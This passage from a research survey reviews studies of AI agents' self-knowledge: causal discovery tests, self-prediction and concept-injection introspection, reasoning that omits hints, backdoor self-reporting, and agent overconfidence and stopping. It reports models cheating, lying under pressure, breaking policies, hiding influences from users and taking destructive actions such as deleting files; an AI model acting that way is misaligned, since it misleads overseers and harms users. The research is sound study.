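The OpenAI models usually found a relevant control but often missed the right dose or a second control needed for the repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models on a companion test that supplied the causal question, so it struggled mainly with deciding what to investigate. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent faults, or of those in which a treatment helped one group and harmed another.

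A short script did nearly as well as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra. The script ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, tested them in that order, and repaired about 51% of the systems, while Astra repaired 53% over three runs. In Deb, Shah and Krishnan's *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), a classical algorithm also recovered causal graphs better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the paper presents those figures as a check on the benchmark rather than a judgment of the models.

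Limited memory accounts for part of the shortfall. Chen and colleagues normally showed an agent only its latest result and its own notes. When shown the full history, GPT-6 Astra both repaired the system and explained the fault in 56% of cases, up from 41%, but GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve.

### A test for a base model

All the models named in these later tests had been through post-training, so we can't tell from their results what they learned from reading alone. Separating the effects of reading and post-training would require a base model whose training text is public. A suitable choice would be a version of Olmo 3 saved before its developers mixed instructions and written-out reasoning into the training text. Because a base model continues documents, the task should look like one, perhaps a laboratory notebook that breaks off where the next experiment belongs. A program would run whatever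 experiment the model wrote, add the result to the notebook and call the model again.

Researchers should use systems that no document describes. They could use random graphs with random names, as Liu and colleagues did. They could also alter the laws of physics, as in NewtonBench, a set of 324 tasks that *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes. Correlations should point to the wrong variable, and some causes should act through others, so that only a controlled comparison gives the right answer.

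The main variable would be the notebook's earlier pages, which could contain no worked examples, examples from a different field (such as tracing a fault in a circuit), or examples of the same task. A model that succeeded with no examples would have learned from its reading both how to experiment and when to do it. If it needed examples from another field, it would have learned the method but not when to apply it. If it succeeded only after seeing examples of the same task, the result would show little more than the Chinchilla test did.

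Researchers should also secretly swap in results from a different graph in some trials. A model that uses its evidence would report the causes in that other graph. In other trials, they should supply good experimental data from the start, because a model that fails even then has a problem with inference, not with choosing experiments. Failure would still be weaker evidence than success, since a better prompt or a larger model might succeed. Repeating the trials on the Olmo 3 versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model would show how much practice adds.

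Even if a model succeeded, that would not show which training text taught it the strategy. To find out, researchers would have to train two models from scratch on equal amounts of text, with accounts of experiments and debugging removed from one model's text. Those accounts would be hard to filter out, because people describe small experiments in many kinds of writing, including recipe comments and complaints about printers.

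## Can models predict and explain their own behaviour?

A model may learn how to investigate an unfamiliar machine from accounts of other people's experiments, but it cannot learn from them how it behaves itself. It may still forecast its own behaviour fairly well from general knowledge of AI assistants, so researchers compare its forecasts with those that another model makes about the same behaviour from the same information. If the first model does better, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs lacks.

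### Self-prediction against an informed outsider

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict small features of answers they had not yet given. In a typical question, they quoted an unfinished sentence and asked what the second character of the model's completion would be. Other questions were whether the model would continue a sequence with an even number, and whether it would recommend the more profitable of two options. The model had to reply immediately, so it could not first write out its answer and inspect it. The researchers then gave it the original prompt in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction.

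Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On kinds of prompt absent from the training, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. A difference in general ability can't explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off after about 10,000 examples, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain them either.

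Models trained on their own behaviour also got better at forecasting how often they would give different answers, although the training examples recorded only the most likely answer. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a well-calibrated forecast would put the chance that the second letter is "a" at 70%. On an animal-naming test, training on its own behaviour cut the average error in Llama's forecasts from 23.0 to 8.7, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3.

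In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had already learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. Where the model's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

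Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given a sentence about the summit of a mountain, the network might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and then extract the second letter, "u", in later layers. This would explain why the models could not beat the simplest guess when asked about longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. The network would have to compose the whole review or story internally before answering.

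When a user asks "Are you sure?", models sometimes abandon a correct answer. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting when it would do this. After training, Llama predicted its own switches with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted them with 76.5% accuracy.

Later studies disagree about whether models predict themselves better than other models do. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without fine-tuning on tasks such as predicting the fifth word of a reply or their own decision in an ethical dilemma. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. But the other models had no record of the target's behaviour, so a model could do better simply by reporting its own first inclination. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave the self-predicting model and the outside model the same training data, and found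 no advantage for self-prediction in Qwen3-8B or Llama 3.1 8B. Model size may explain the different results, since those two models are small and Binder and colleagues had found almost no advantage in GPT-3.5, but the tasks also differed.

### Habits that nobody described

A model can also describe a habit it picked up in training without being told about it. Betley, Bao and colleagues, in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice economic decisions in which the chosen answer was always the riskier one. The word "risk" never appeared in the examples. When they asked the model to describe itself, it used words such as "bold" and "reckless". A version trained to be cautious reported a lower appetite for risk. Models fine-tuned on programs with security holes described their own code as insecure.

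The models could also distinguish between several habits. In one version, the assistant had one attitude to risk, while characters such as "my friend Lucy" and a family doctor had others, and the model described each correctly. Models were much worse at reporting backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. In multiple-choice questions, they had some ability to tell whether they had a backdoor, but they could not name the trigger in answer to an open question unless they had received extra training.

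These results do not demonstrate privileged access. Anyone who read a few hundred of the training examples could also conclude that the model prefers risky options, and Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection excludes facts that follow from the training data. The model may not be inspecting itself at all. Fine-tuning could have pushed it towards writing as a reckless character who both takes gambles and calls himself bold.

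But the experiments are evidence against the idea that models always describe themselves by repeating the standard account of an AI assistant, since that account would have been the same after either kind of training. They also suggest that a developer who doesn't know a dataset contains insecure code might find out by asking a model trained on it.

### Planting a concept inside the network

Conversation alone cannot show whether a report about an internal state is true, because models have read countless human descriptions of looking inward and can imitate them. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by creating the internal state himself. As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded a Claude model's activations when a prompt asked about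 a particular word, and subtracted the average for other words. The remainder $v$ roughly represents the concept. He then added it to the activations $h$ while the model handled an unrelated prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria:

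- **Accuracy.** The description has to be true.
- **Grounding.** It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its developers taught it to say so fails this criterion.
- **Internality.** The influence must run inside the network. A model that notices it keeps mentioning bread, and concludes that bread is on its mind, has only read its own output.
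- **Metacognitive representation.** The network must represent the fact that it is in the state before it reports it. An injected urge to say "love" could complete the sentence "I am thinking about" without any such recognition.

The experiment addresses the last criterion only indirectly, with a question about whether the model notices anything, since an urge to say a word doesn't by itself produce a "yes". A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought and identified the concept before mentioning the word in any other way.

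With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections did not make Claude more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't account for the successes. But when Lindsey used a prompt that merely asked whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 injected trials produced an answer that suggested awareness.

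Base models gave many false alarms, and none succeeded more often than it gave a false alarm. Learning to predict text therefore did not seem to be enough to produce this ability, or at least to reveal it. But post-training did not always help, since some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also gave many false alarms.

Lindsey tested whether Claude can tell its own output from text that someone else put there. He placed the word "bread" in Claude's turn, where it made no sense, and asked about it. Claude called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations that preceded the word, Claude accepted it as intentional. So Claude used traces of its earlier processing, as well as the visible text, to decide whether it had meant to say the word. An agent could use such traces to recognise which commands were its own, but it could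 still treat its own delete command as a sign that someone had checked the directory.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two of the largest open models, using 821 concepts. At the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies. It named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer, and 74.8% of its wrong guesses were "apple". The model apparently registered that something was odd and guessed what it was. Strong injections also led it to make other false claims. In one setting, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to make false claims does not explain all of the effect.

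### When the visible text is enough

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether even detecting an injection involves awareness of an internal state. They added a condition in which they did not alter the activations directly, but used a prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also classified many of the obsession prompts as injections. The models still could not distinguish the two when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer. Their reports are therefore consistent with a general sensitivity to anything unusual. The researchers could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, because only Anthropic can change those models' activations.

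Singh and colleagues also found a simpler flaw in another kind of experiment. Ji-An and colleagues had measured a model's activations on a series of sentences, sorted the sentences into two groups by the result, and shown the model examples from each group. The model could then predict the group of a new sentence, which looked like knowledge of its own activations. But Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did as well or better using only the words of the sentences as they enter the network, before any layer has processed them. When they trained the activation measure on shuffled labels, so that its groups no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the same group.

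Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models can control their activations on request. But a model told to make its activations more "moral" can do so by writing a more moral sentence. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) removed that option in *In-Context Neurofeedback* by having four open models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score computed from their activations. The models showed no reliable control over the score.

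A model can also infer facts about itself from its own output. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) studied models' reports about their temperature, a setting that determines how randomly each token is drawn. In an earlier study, a model had written a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues told models to write either a factual sentence or a crazy one. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence. The models also judged their own temperature no better than another model that saw the same prompt and sentence.

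Song and colleagues compare the original result to someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that an experimenter used on them while they slept, and announces that they have a fever. They would call a process introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. But sampling temperature is a hard case for a language model, because the program applies the setting after the network has computed its probabilities. The network has no internal record of the setting and can only infer it from the output tokens. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't report states the network does compute.

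### Forecasts of behaviour across many situations

People who deploy agents mostly want to know how a model tends to behave, such as how often it will give in to pressure or break a rule. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested forecasts of this kind with nine evaluations and 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. The behaviours tested included giving in to pushback, cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and breaking policies as an agent.

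Each evaluation had many conditions. In the pushback evaluation, each condition was an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned correct answers in that subject. They then asked the model to predict its rate for each condition and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predicted rates rose and fell exactly in line with the measured ones, and 0 would mean the two had no linear relationship.

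| What the models were shown | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models asked about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Models' predictions of their own behaviour were almost useless when they were given only a description rather than the exact items. Seeing the exact items helped, but the predictions were no less accurate when the question didn't refer to the model. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was a better guide to a model's behaviour than its own predictions. Giving the model a record of its own behaviour in other conditions raised the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour to +0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached +0.28 when predicting that model's behaviour from the same record.

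Such a result would mean little if all models behaved alike, because no model would have distinctive behaviour to know about. Only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to a model on general-knowledge questions, where models mostly find the same subjects hard, but the figure was about 97% on tests of whether agents break policy. Those tests are the closest to an agent clearing a server, and the models predicted their own behaviour poorly on them too. However, the models saw only the opening of each task, so they may have failed because a long interaction is hard to foresee.

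Naming the model did change its answers on evaluations where a high rate is harmful. Models that saw only a description put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than that of an AI agent in general. On PropensityBench, which measures misuse under pressure, they denied almost everything when asked about themselves but gave graded answers about other agents. A model's claim that it would never delete a backup without asking is therefore weak evidence about that model, and a developer who wants a forecast should probably ask what a capable AI agent would do in the same situation.

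Frontier models did not show detectably better self-knowledge, although the margin of error allows for a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar think the models have learned from text how AI assistants generally behave. Ordinary training does not reward them for tracking their own tendencies. Fine-tuning four models on records of their behaviour taught them to predict it, but only for the kind of question used in training. The fine-tuning also changed their behaviour, so a model's predictions could describe how it behaved before.

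### Reasons missing from the written reasoning

Explaining an action after the fact raises a similar problem. Suppose the agent on the server deletes a directory because its name contains "old", but the only reason it gives is that nobody has opened the files for a year. Both facts are true, and the explanation sounds responsible. But an administrator who relied on it would wrongly expect the agent to keep another directory called "old" if someone had opened its files yesterday.

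The same network generates a model's written reasoning and its answer, and the reasoning may leave out things that affected the answer. The whole prompt is still in context when the network produces the answer, so a detail of the prompt can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. When researchers planted errors in models' reasoning, the models often still reached the right answer without mentioning the error, which suggests that their answers did not always depend on the written steps.

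Training does little to make a model's written reasoning complete. Worked solutions on the web usually explain why an answer is right but leave out how the writer arrived at it. A model trained with rewards for correct answers also gets the same reward whether or not its reasoning mentions a shortcut it took.

Researchers can measure how often a model's explanation omits an influence on its answer by introducing that influence themselves. They ask a question, ask it again with a misleading hint, and pick out the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the hint suggests. *Lie to Me* (2026) defines the faithfulness rate as the share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 such cases from open-weight reasoning models, which write out private "thinking" before the answer that the user sees. The thinking mentioned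 the hint in about 88% of cases, but in 55.4% of cases the hint appeared only in the thinking. In another 11.8% it appeared in neither the thinking nor the answer, so a user who read only the answers would have seen no sign of the hint's influence about two-thirds of the time.

Those figures probably overstate how often the thinking reveals a hint's influence, because the study looked for keywords that refer to the hint, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. The gap between thinking and answer also matters for safeguards, since a monitor that reads the thinking has much more information than a user who sees only the answer.

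Another way to test an explanation is to ask the model what would have changed its decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, had seven models guess from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. Each model then had to change those details so that its guess would be reversed. In a new conversation, 97% of these changes reversed the guess, but they were usually far larger than necessary. In a similar task with house prices, the OpenAI model o3 often proposed the largest house the task allowed. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the changes in the income task reversed the guess, because the models typically changed the details too little.

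A model's explanation of its own behaviour can leave out an important cause and still contain some information that an outsider lacks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared a model's self-explanations with explanations written by other models that had seen only its inputs and outputs. The self-explanations were more useful for predicting what the model would do, even when the other models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its private reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce private reasoning, also showed the advantage.

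### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked models to predict. Binder and colleagues succeeded with questions about a word or number that the network is about to produce. A single run of the network can contain everything needed for that forecast, so a little training can teach the model to report it. But a tendency to delete files without asking shows up only across many prompts, and the result of each depends on what the agent finds along the way. Blandfort and Pawar point out that no single run contains such a rate. This would account for their weak correlations and for the failures on film reviews. It explains less well why Llama had no advantage on "Are you sure?", because switching an answer takes only one short reply.

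The studies also use different standards for self-knowledge. Betley and colleagues require only that a model describe its behaviour accurately without examples in the prompt. Binder and colleagues require it to predict its behaviour better than an outsider can, and Singh and colleagues require evidence that it represents its own states as its own. Binder's result does not meet Singh's standard, since a model can simulate its next word without representing anything about itself. This hardly matters for predicting an agent, because an administrator can use an accurate forecast however it was produced.

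The experiments suggest that models have a narrow kind of privileged access, to what they are about to output and perhaps to whether their processing has been disturbed. They give little reason to think that current models can accurately describe their own tendencies as agents. To predict whether it will succeed at a task, a model must also judge how hard the task is.

### Copies that differ only in their weights

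To test whether a model predicts its own behaviour from self-knowledge or from a good theory of AI assistants, researchers need models that behave differently for reasons no document reveals. They could fine-tune one open model many times on the same examples in different random orders. The copies would have the same name, developer and training text, and would differ only in their weights. Each copy would first forecast how often it would delete a backup with no known owner in each of a set of server-cleaning tasks, without seeing any record of its past behaviour. The researchers would then run each copy through the tasks many times and measure how often it did so.

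Let $y_{im}$ be the measured rate of copy $m$ on task $i$, and $\hat y_{im}$ its forecast. The researchers would subtract the average over all the copies from both and calculate the correlation

$$r\big(\hat y_{im}-\bar{\hat y}_{i},\; y_{im}-\bar y_{i}\big).$$

If the copies relied only on a theory of AI assistants, they would all make the same forecast, apart from random variation. The correlation between their forecasts and their behaviour would then be near zero, however good the theory was. A clearly positive correlation would mean that the copies had information about their own weights that no outsider could have read.

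If the copies turn out too alike for this to work, the researchers would have to deliberately train different habits into them and give an outside model the same training examples before it makes its forecasts. They should also ask each copy which of two tasks it is more likely to mishandle, since models that deny any bad behaviour may still rank the tasks correctly.

Researchers should also ask the same copies to predict the second letter of their next answer. If the copies could do that but not forecast their deletions, the difference between a single output and a tendency would probably explain the conflicting results. If they failed at both, the researchers could fine-tune them on their own short answers, as Binder and colleagues did, and see whether the forecasts of deletions improved too.

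## Do agents know when they are likely to fail?

An agent's forecast of its own success can help it decide whether to start a task and whether to give up partway through.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it rates as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give likely successes higher probabilities than likely failures. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and complete 50. The first forecasts 50% for every task, so it is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in choosing which tasks to attempt. The second forecasts 90% for each task it goes on to complete and 80% for each one it goes on to fail. It discriminates perfectly, but its average forecast of 85% is far too high. Anyone with a record of the second agent's results could correct for this by reading 80% as a prediction of failure. A similar record wouldn't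 make the first agent's forecasts useful for choosing tasks, because they are all the same.

Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was fairly good at ranking mathematical problems by how likely it was to solve them, but its probabilities were far too high, as Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked the model to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and 87 remained after an audit. The model's average forecast for these was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). It resolved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70,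 and its AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.714. The model may have looked more overconfident than it usually is because it chose its own problems, and a search for solvable problems tends to turn up those whose difficulty it has underestimated.

### Forecasts before and during a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they were more likely to solve. Overconfidence fell steadily with general ability only among the Claude models.

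The researchers then offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each worth $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for an incorrect one. The models saw the results of the contracts they had accepted. Half the tasks came from a pool that all the models had solved and half from a pool that none had, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. All the models kept forecasting success rates above 50%. But by the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and roughly broke even. Because the same tasks were easy or impossible for every model, a model could do well by judging a task's difficulty, without knowing anything particular about itself.

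Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions followed from their forecasts. Each model quite consistently accepted contracts when its forecast was above a threshold, which could depend on how much it had earned so far. The choices fitted a somewhat cautious decision-maker who believed the forecasts, so the models chose badly mainly because their forecasts were too high.

In a third experiment, ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a problem in a real software project. After every tool call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would complete, so at first their estimates got better at distinguishing those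 tasks from the ones they would fail. They then slowly gained confidence on the tasks they would fail, and their estimates got worse at distinguishing the two. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used separate copies of a model to forecast whether an agent built on the same model would succeed. One copy saw only the task and the existing code. Others watched the work in progress or reviewed the finished repair. The table shows by how many percentage points the average forecast exceeded the actual success rate on 100 harder software tasks.

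| Model in Kaddour and colleagues | Actual success rate | Excess before the work | Excess after an ordinary review | Excess after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 | +39 | +26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 | +55 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 | +34 | +20 |

Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast of success was 99% before the work and 77% after an ordinary review, but its actual success rate was 22%. All three models ranked successes above failures slightly less well after seeing the finished repair than before the work, although the differences were within the margin of error.

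For the last column, the researchers asked the reviewer to look for problems before giving a probability. In one task where the repair failed, an ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave it 25%.

However, the instruction to look for bugs did not always help agents distinguish successful repairs from failed ones. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its forecasts by about 11 points for successful repairs and 12 for failed ones. Rescaling its ordinary forecasts with a simple statistical formula gave much better calibration than the instruction did. Gemini and Claude lowered their forecasts more for failed repairs than for successful ones, which suggests that they had found real faults, but neither result was statistically significant. Gemini's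 sample included only 22 successes.

The copies that watched the work usually lost confidence as it went on. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. But it fell at least as much during successful attempts as during failures, so a rule that stopped the agent whenever Claude lost confidence would also have stopped attempts that went on to succeed. The Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiments gained confidence, perhaps because they were assessing work they were still doing themselves, though the tasks and models also differed.

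### What a wrong forecast costs

Suppose an agent gains 1 from success, loses 3 from failure and gets nothing if it declines. If its chance of success is $p$, acting is worth on average

$$p \times 1 - (1-p)\times 3 = 4p - 3.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75, so the agent should decline any task with a lower chance of success.

If an agent forecasts a 77% chance of success, the expected value of acting is $4 \times 0.77 - 3 = +0.08$, so it goes ahead. If its true chance is 22%, the expected value is $4 \times 0.22 - 3 = -2.12$. Over 100 such tasks, the forecast implies a gain of 8, but the agent gains 22 from its successes and loses 234 from its failures, for a net loss of 212. The decision rule is sound, so the loss comes from the inaccurate forecast.

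Gemini's average forecast after searching for bugs was about 62%. An agent that gave every task this forecast would decline them all and lose nothing, even if it had learned nothing about individual tasks from the search. To make a profit, it would also have to distinguish tasks it was likely to complete from tasks it was likely to fail. An agent that accepted only the 22 tasks it would complete would gain 22.

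An agent with some ability to rank tasks by its chance of success may still fail too often on the top-ranked ones to justify attempting them. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra resolved 23.5% of the conjectures it rated highest, so at these stakes it would still lose about 2 per attempt on them. Its ranking is useful to a mathematician deciding how to use computing time, when a failed attempt does little harm, but it would not justify going ahead on the shared server, where a failure might mean losing a dataset.

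### Have newer models closed the gap?

Models from late 2026 are still overconfident. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agents could test their solutions on the cases provided, and a program then scored the solutions on hidden cases. When asked to forecast each run's hidden score from its log, all 14 models overestimated, by 21 points on average. The ranges they gave as 80% likely to contain the score contained it only 55% of the time.

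The same agents were good at choosing among their own versions. The one they submitted scored on average less than 2 points below their best. They were worse at predicting how a solution would perform under conditions they had not tested. In half of the runs, the agent mentioned that its work might not generalise, but the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as the others. In a follow-up experiment, giving agents an extra hour and telling them to validate each change did not improve their scores, perhaps because their checks resembled the cases they already had. The agents were forecasting their scores, not their chance of success. Cole and colleagues had also rejected tasks on which frontier models did well, which probably made the models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary work.

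Stronger models can appear better calibrated simply because they succeed more often. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three open models to forecast their success on command-line tasks. On the easier of two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points, compared with 22 and 38 for two much smaller models. But the average forecasts of all three were between roughly 77% and 86%, while their success rates ranged from 42% to 73%, so most of the difference in overconfidence came from how often the models succeeded. On the harder set, the smaller models lowered their forecasts considerably but were still overconfident.

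Agents can also be overconfident outside programming. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents built models to forecast financial returns. When agents running Anthropic's Opus concluded that their model would beat a simple benchmark, they gave this a 59% chance on average, but it happened 41% of the time. In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed small experiments and forecast the results. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol gave probabilities that were too high on average, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low. The Claude models might still be overconfident about their own work, since forecasting an experiment's result is different from forecasting one's own success.

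### Rewarding honest uncertainty

Ordinary reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence $q$ along with each answer, and used the reward

$$R = c - (q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Suppose a guess has a 30% chance of being right. The ordinary reward averages 0.3 whatever confidence the model states. Under the new reward, claiming 100% confidence brings an average of −0.4, while claiming 30% brings 0.09, the highest possible for that guess. Damani and colleagues proved that the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being right.

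With a badly designed reward, a model could learn to give wrong answers and earn credit for reporting no confidence in them. The formula above prevents this, but some other scoring rules do not. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards reduced accuracy, especially on harder questions.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that required combining several passages of text. They grouped its answers by stated confidence and measured calibration error, the average difference between a group's confidence and its accuracy. This error was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the new reward, with almost the same accuracy. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.21 with the new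 reward. Some of the improvement carried over to other questions, but the model stated its confidence only after it had worked out an answer.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applied a similar reward to an agent. At each step, a 7-billion-parameter model estimated its chance of finishing a simulated household task, and training compared this estimate with the eventual result. The model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. From the first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it was likely to fail. It was worse at telling successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same task, which it would need to do to know when to give up partway through. Both experiments show that training can reduce the gap in small models on narrow tasks. A frontier agent would also need good forecasts for kinds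 of work its training didn't cover.

### From doubt to stopping

Even a good forecast is useful only if the agent acts on it. The near-rational decisions in the contract experiment may be partly due to the prompt, which asked for a probability and a decision in the same reply. Agents that aren't asked for a probability often continue despite good reasons to stop. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents facing a persistent fault usually found the evidence early but kept working. Giving them a tool for handing the problem to a person made them stop sooner, but one model then sometimes gave up on temporary faults, and its success rate on those fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly judged a source's results useless but kept querying it.

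Agents can also stop too late. For *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed by a single change to the instruction, tools or situation, which meant that the agent should refuse or ask instead of acting. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a traveller's flight before discovering that there was no suitable replacement, and only then reported that they could not rebook. How well a model recognised when not to act was largely independent of its general skill at tasks.

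### Evidence that would justify relying on the agent

To justify letting an agent decide when to stop, researchers would need to show that its decisions lead to good results on the kind of work it will do. They could give it new tasks with the stakes used above and let it decline any of them. They would then have it attempt the declined tasks on a disposable copy of the system, to see how many the agent could have completed.

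The agent's success rate on the tasks it accepted would have to be reliably above 75%. Completing 80 out of 100 would not be enough, because the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 87%. With 85, it would run from about 77% to 91%, which would be enough. The agent would also have to accept enough tasks to be useful, and score higher than a simple rule based on past success rates for each type of task. If the rule did equally well, an administrator could use it instead of the agent's judgment. The scoring should include consequences that the agent can't check, such as whether a colleague later misses a file.

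This kind of test becomes impractical when a failure would be very harmful. If losing the only copy of a database would do 999 times as much harm as a success would do good, the agent should act only if its chance of success is above 99.9%. Even 3,000 attempts without a failure would barely establish that at 95% confidence, and researchers would have to repeat the test for each new model. An agent that doubts it will succeed at such an action may have good reason to stop, but feeling confident is not enough reason to go ahead.

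## Why models do well at programming and local logic

An overconfident agent does less harm if it quickly discovers its mistakes, which it can often do in programming by running the code. LeCun exempts programming and mathematics from his doubts about language models. Models probably do well in these fields partly because related facts appear close together in text, so a model can learn reliable short inferences and join them into longer ones. Another likely cause is that developers can run the programs a model writes and train it on the results.

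### Facts that appear together

Writing out intermediate steps often improves a language model's answer, even though the steps add no new information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute this to how documents are organised. An encyclopedia article on France names the capital, and the article on Paris describes its climate, but few articles on France describe Paris's climate. A model asked about the climate of France's capital is therefore more likely to answer correctly if it writes "Paris" first. Each step is a local inference, which links a few closely related facts.

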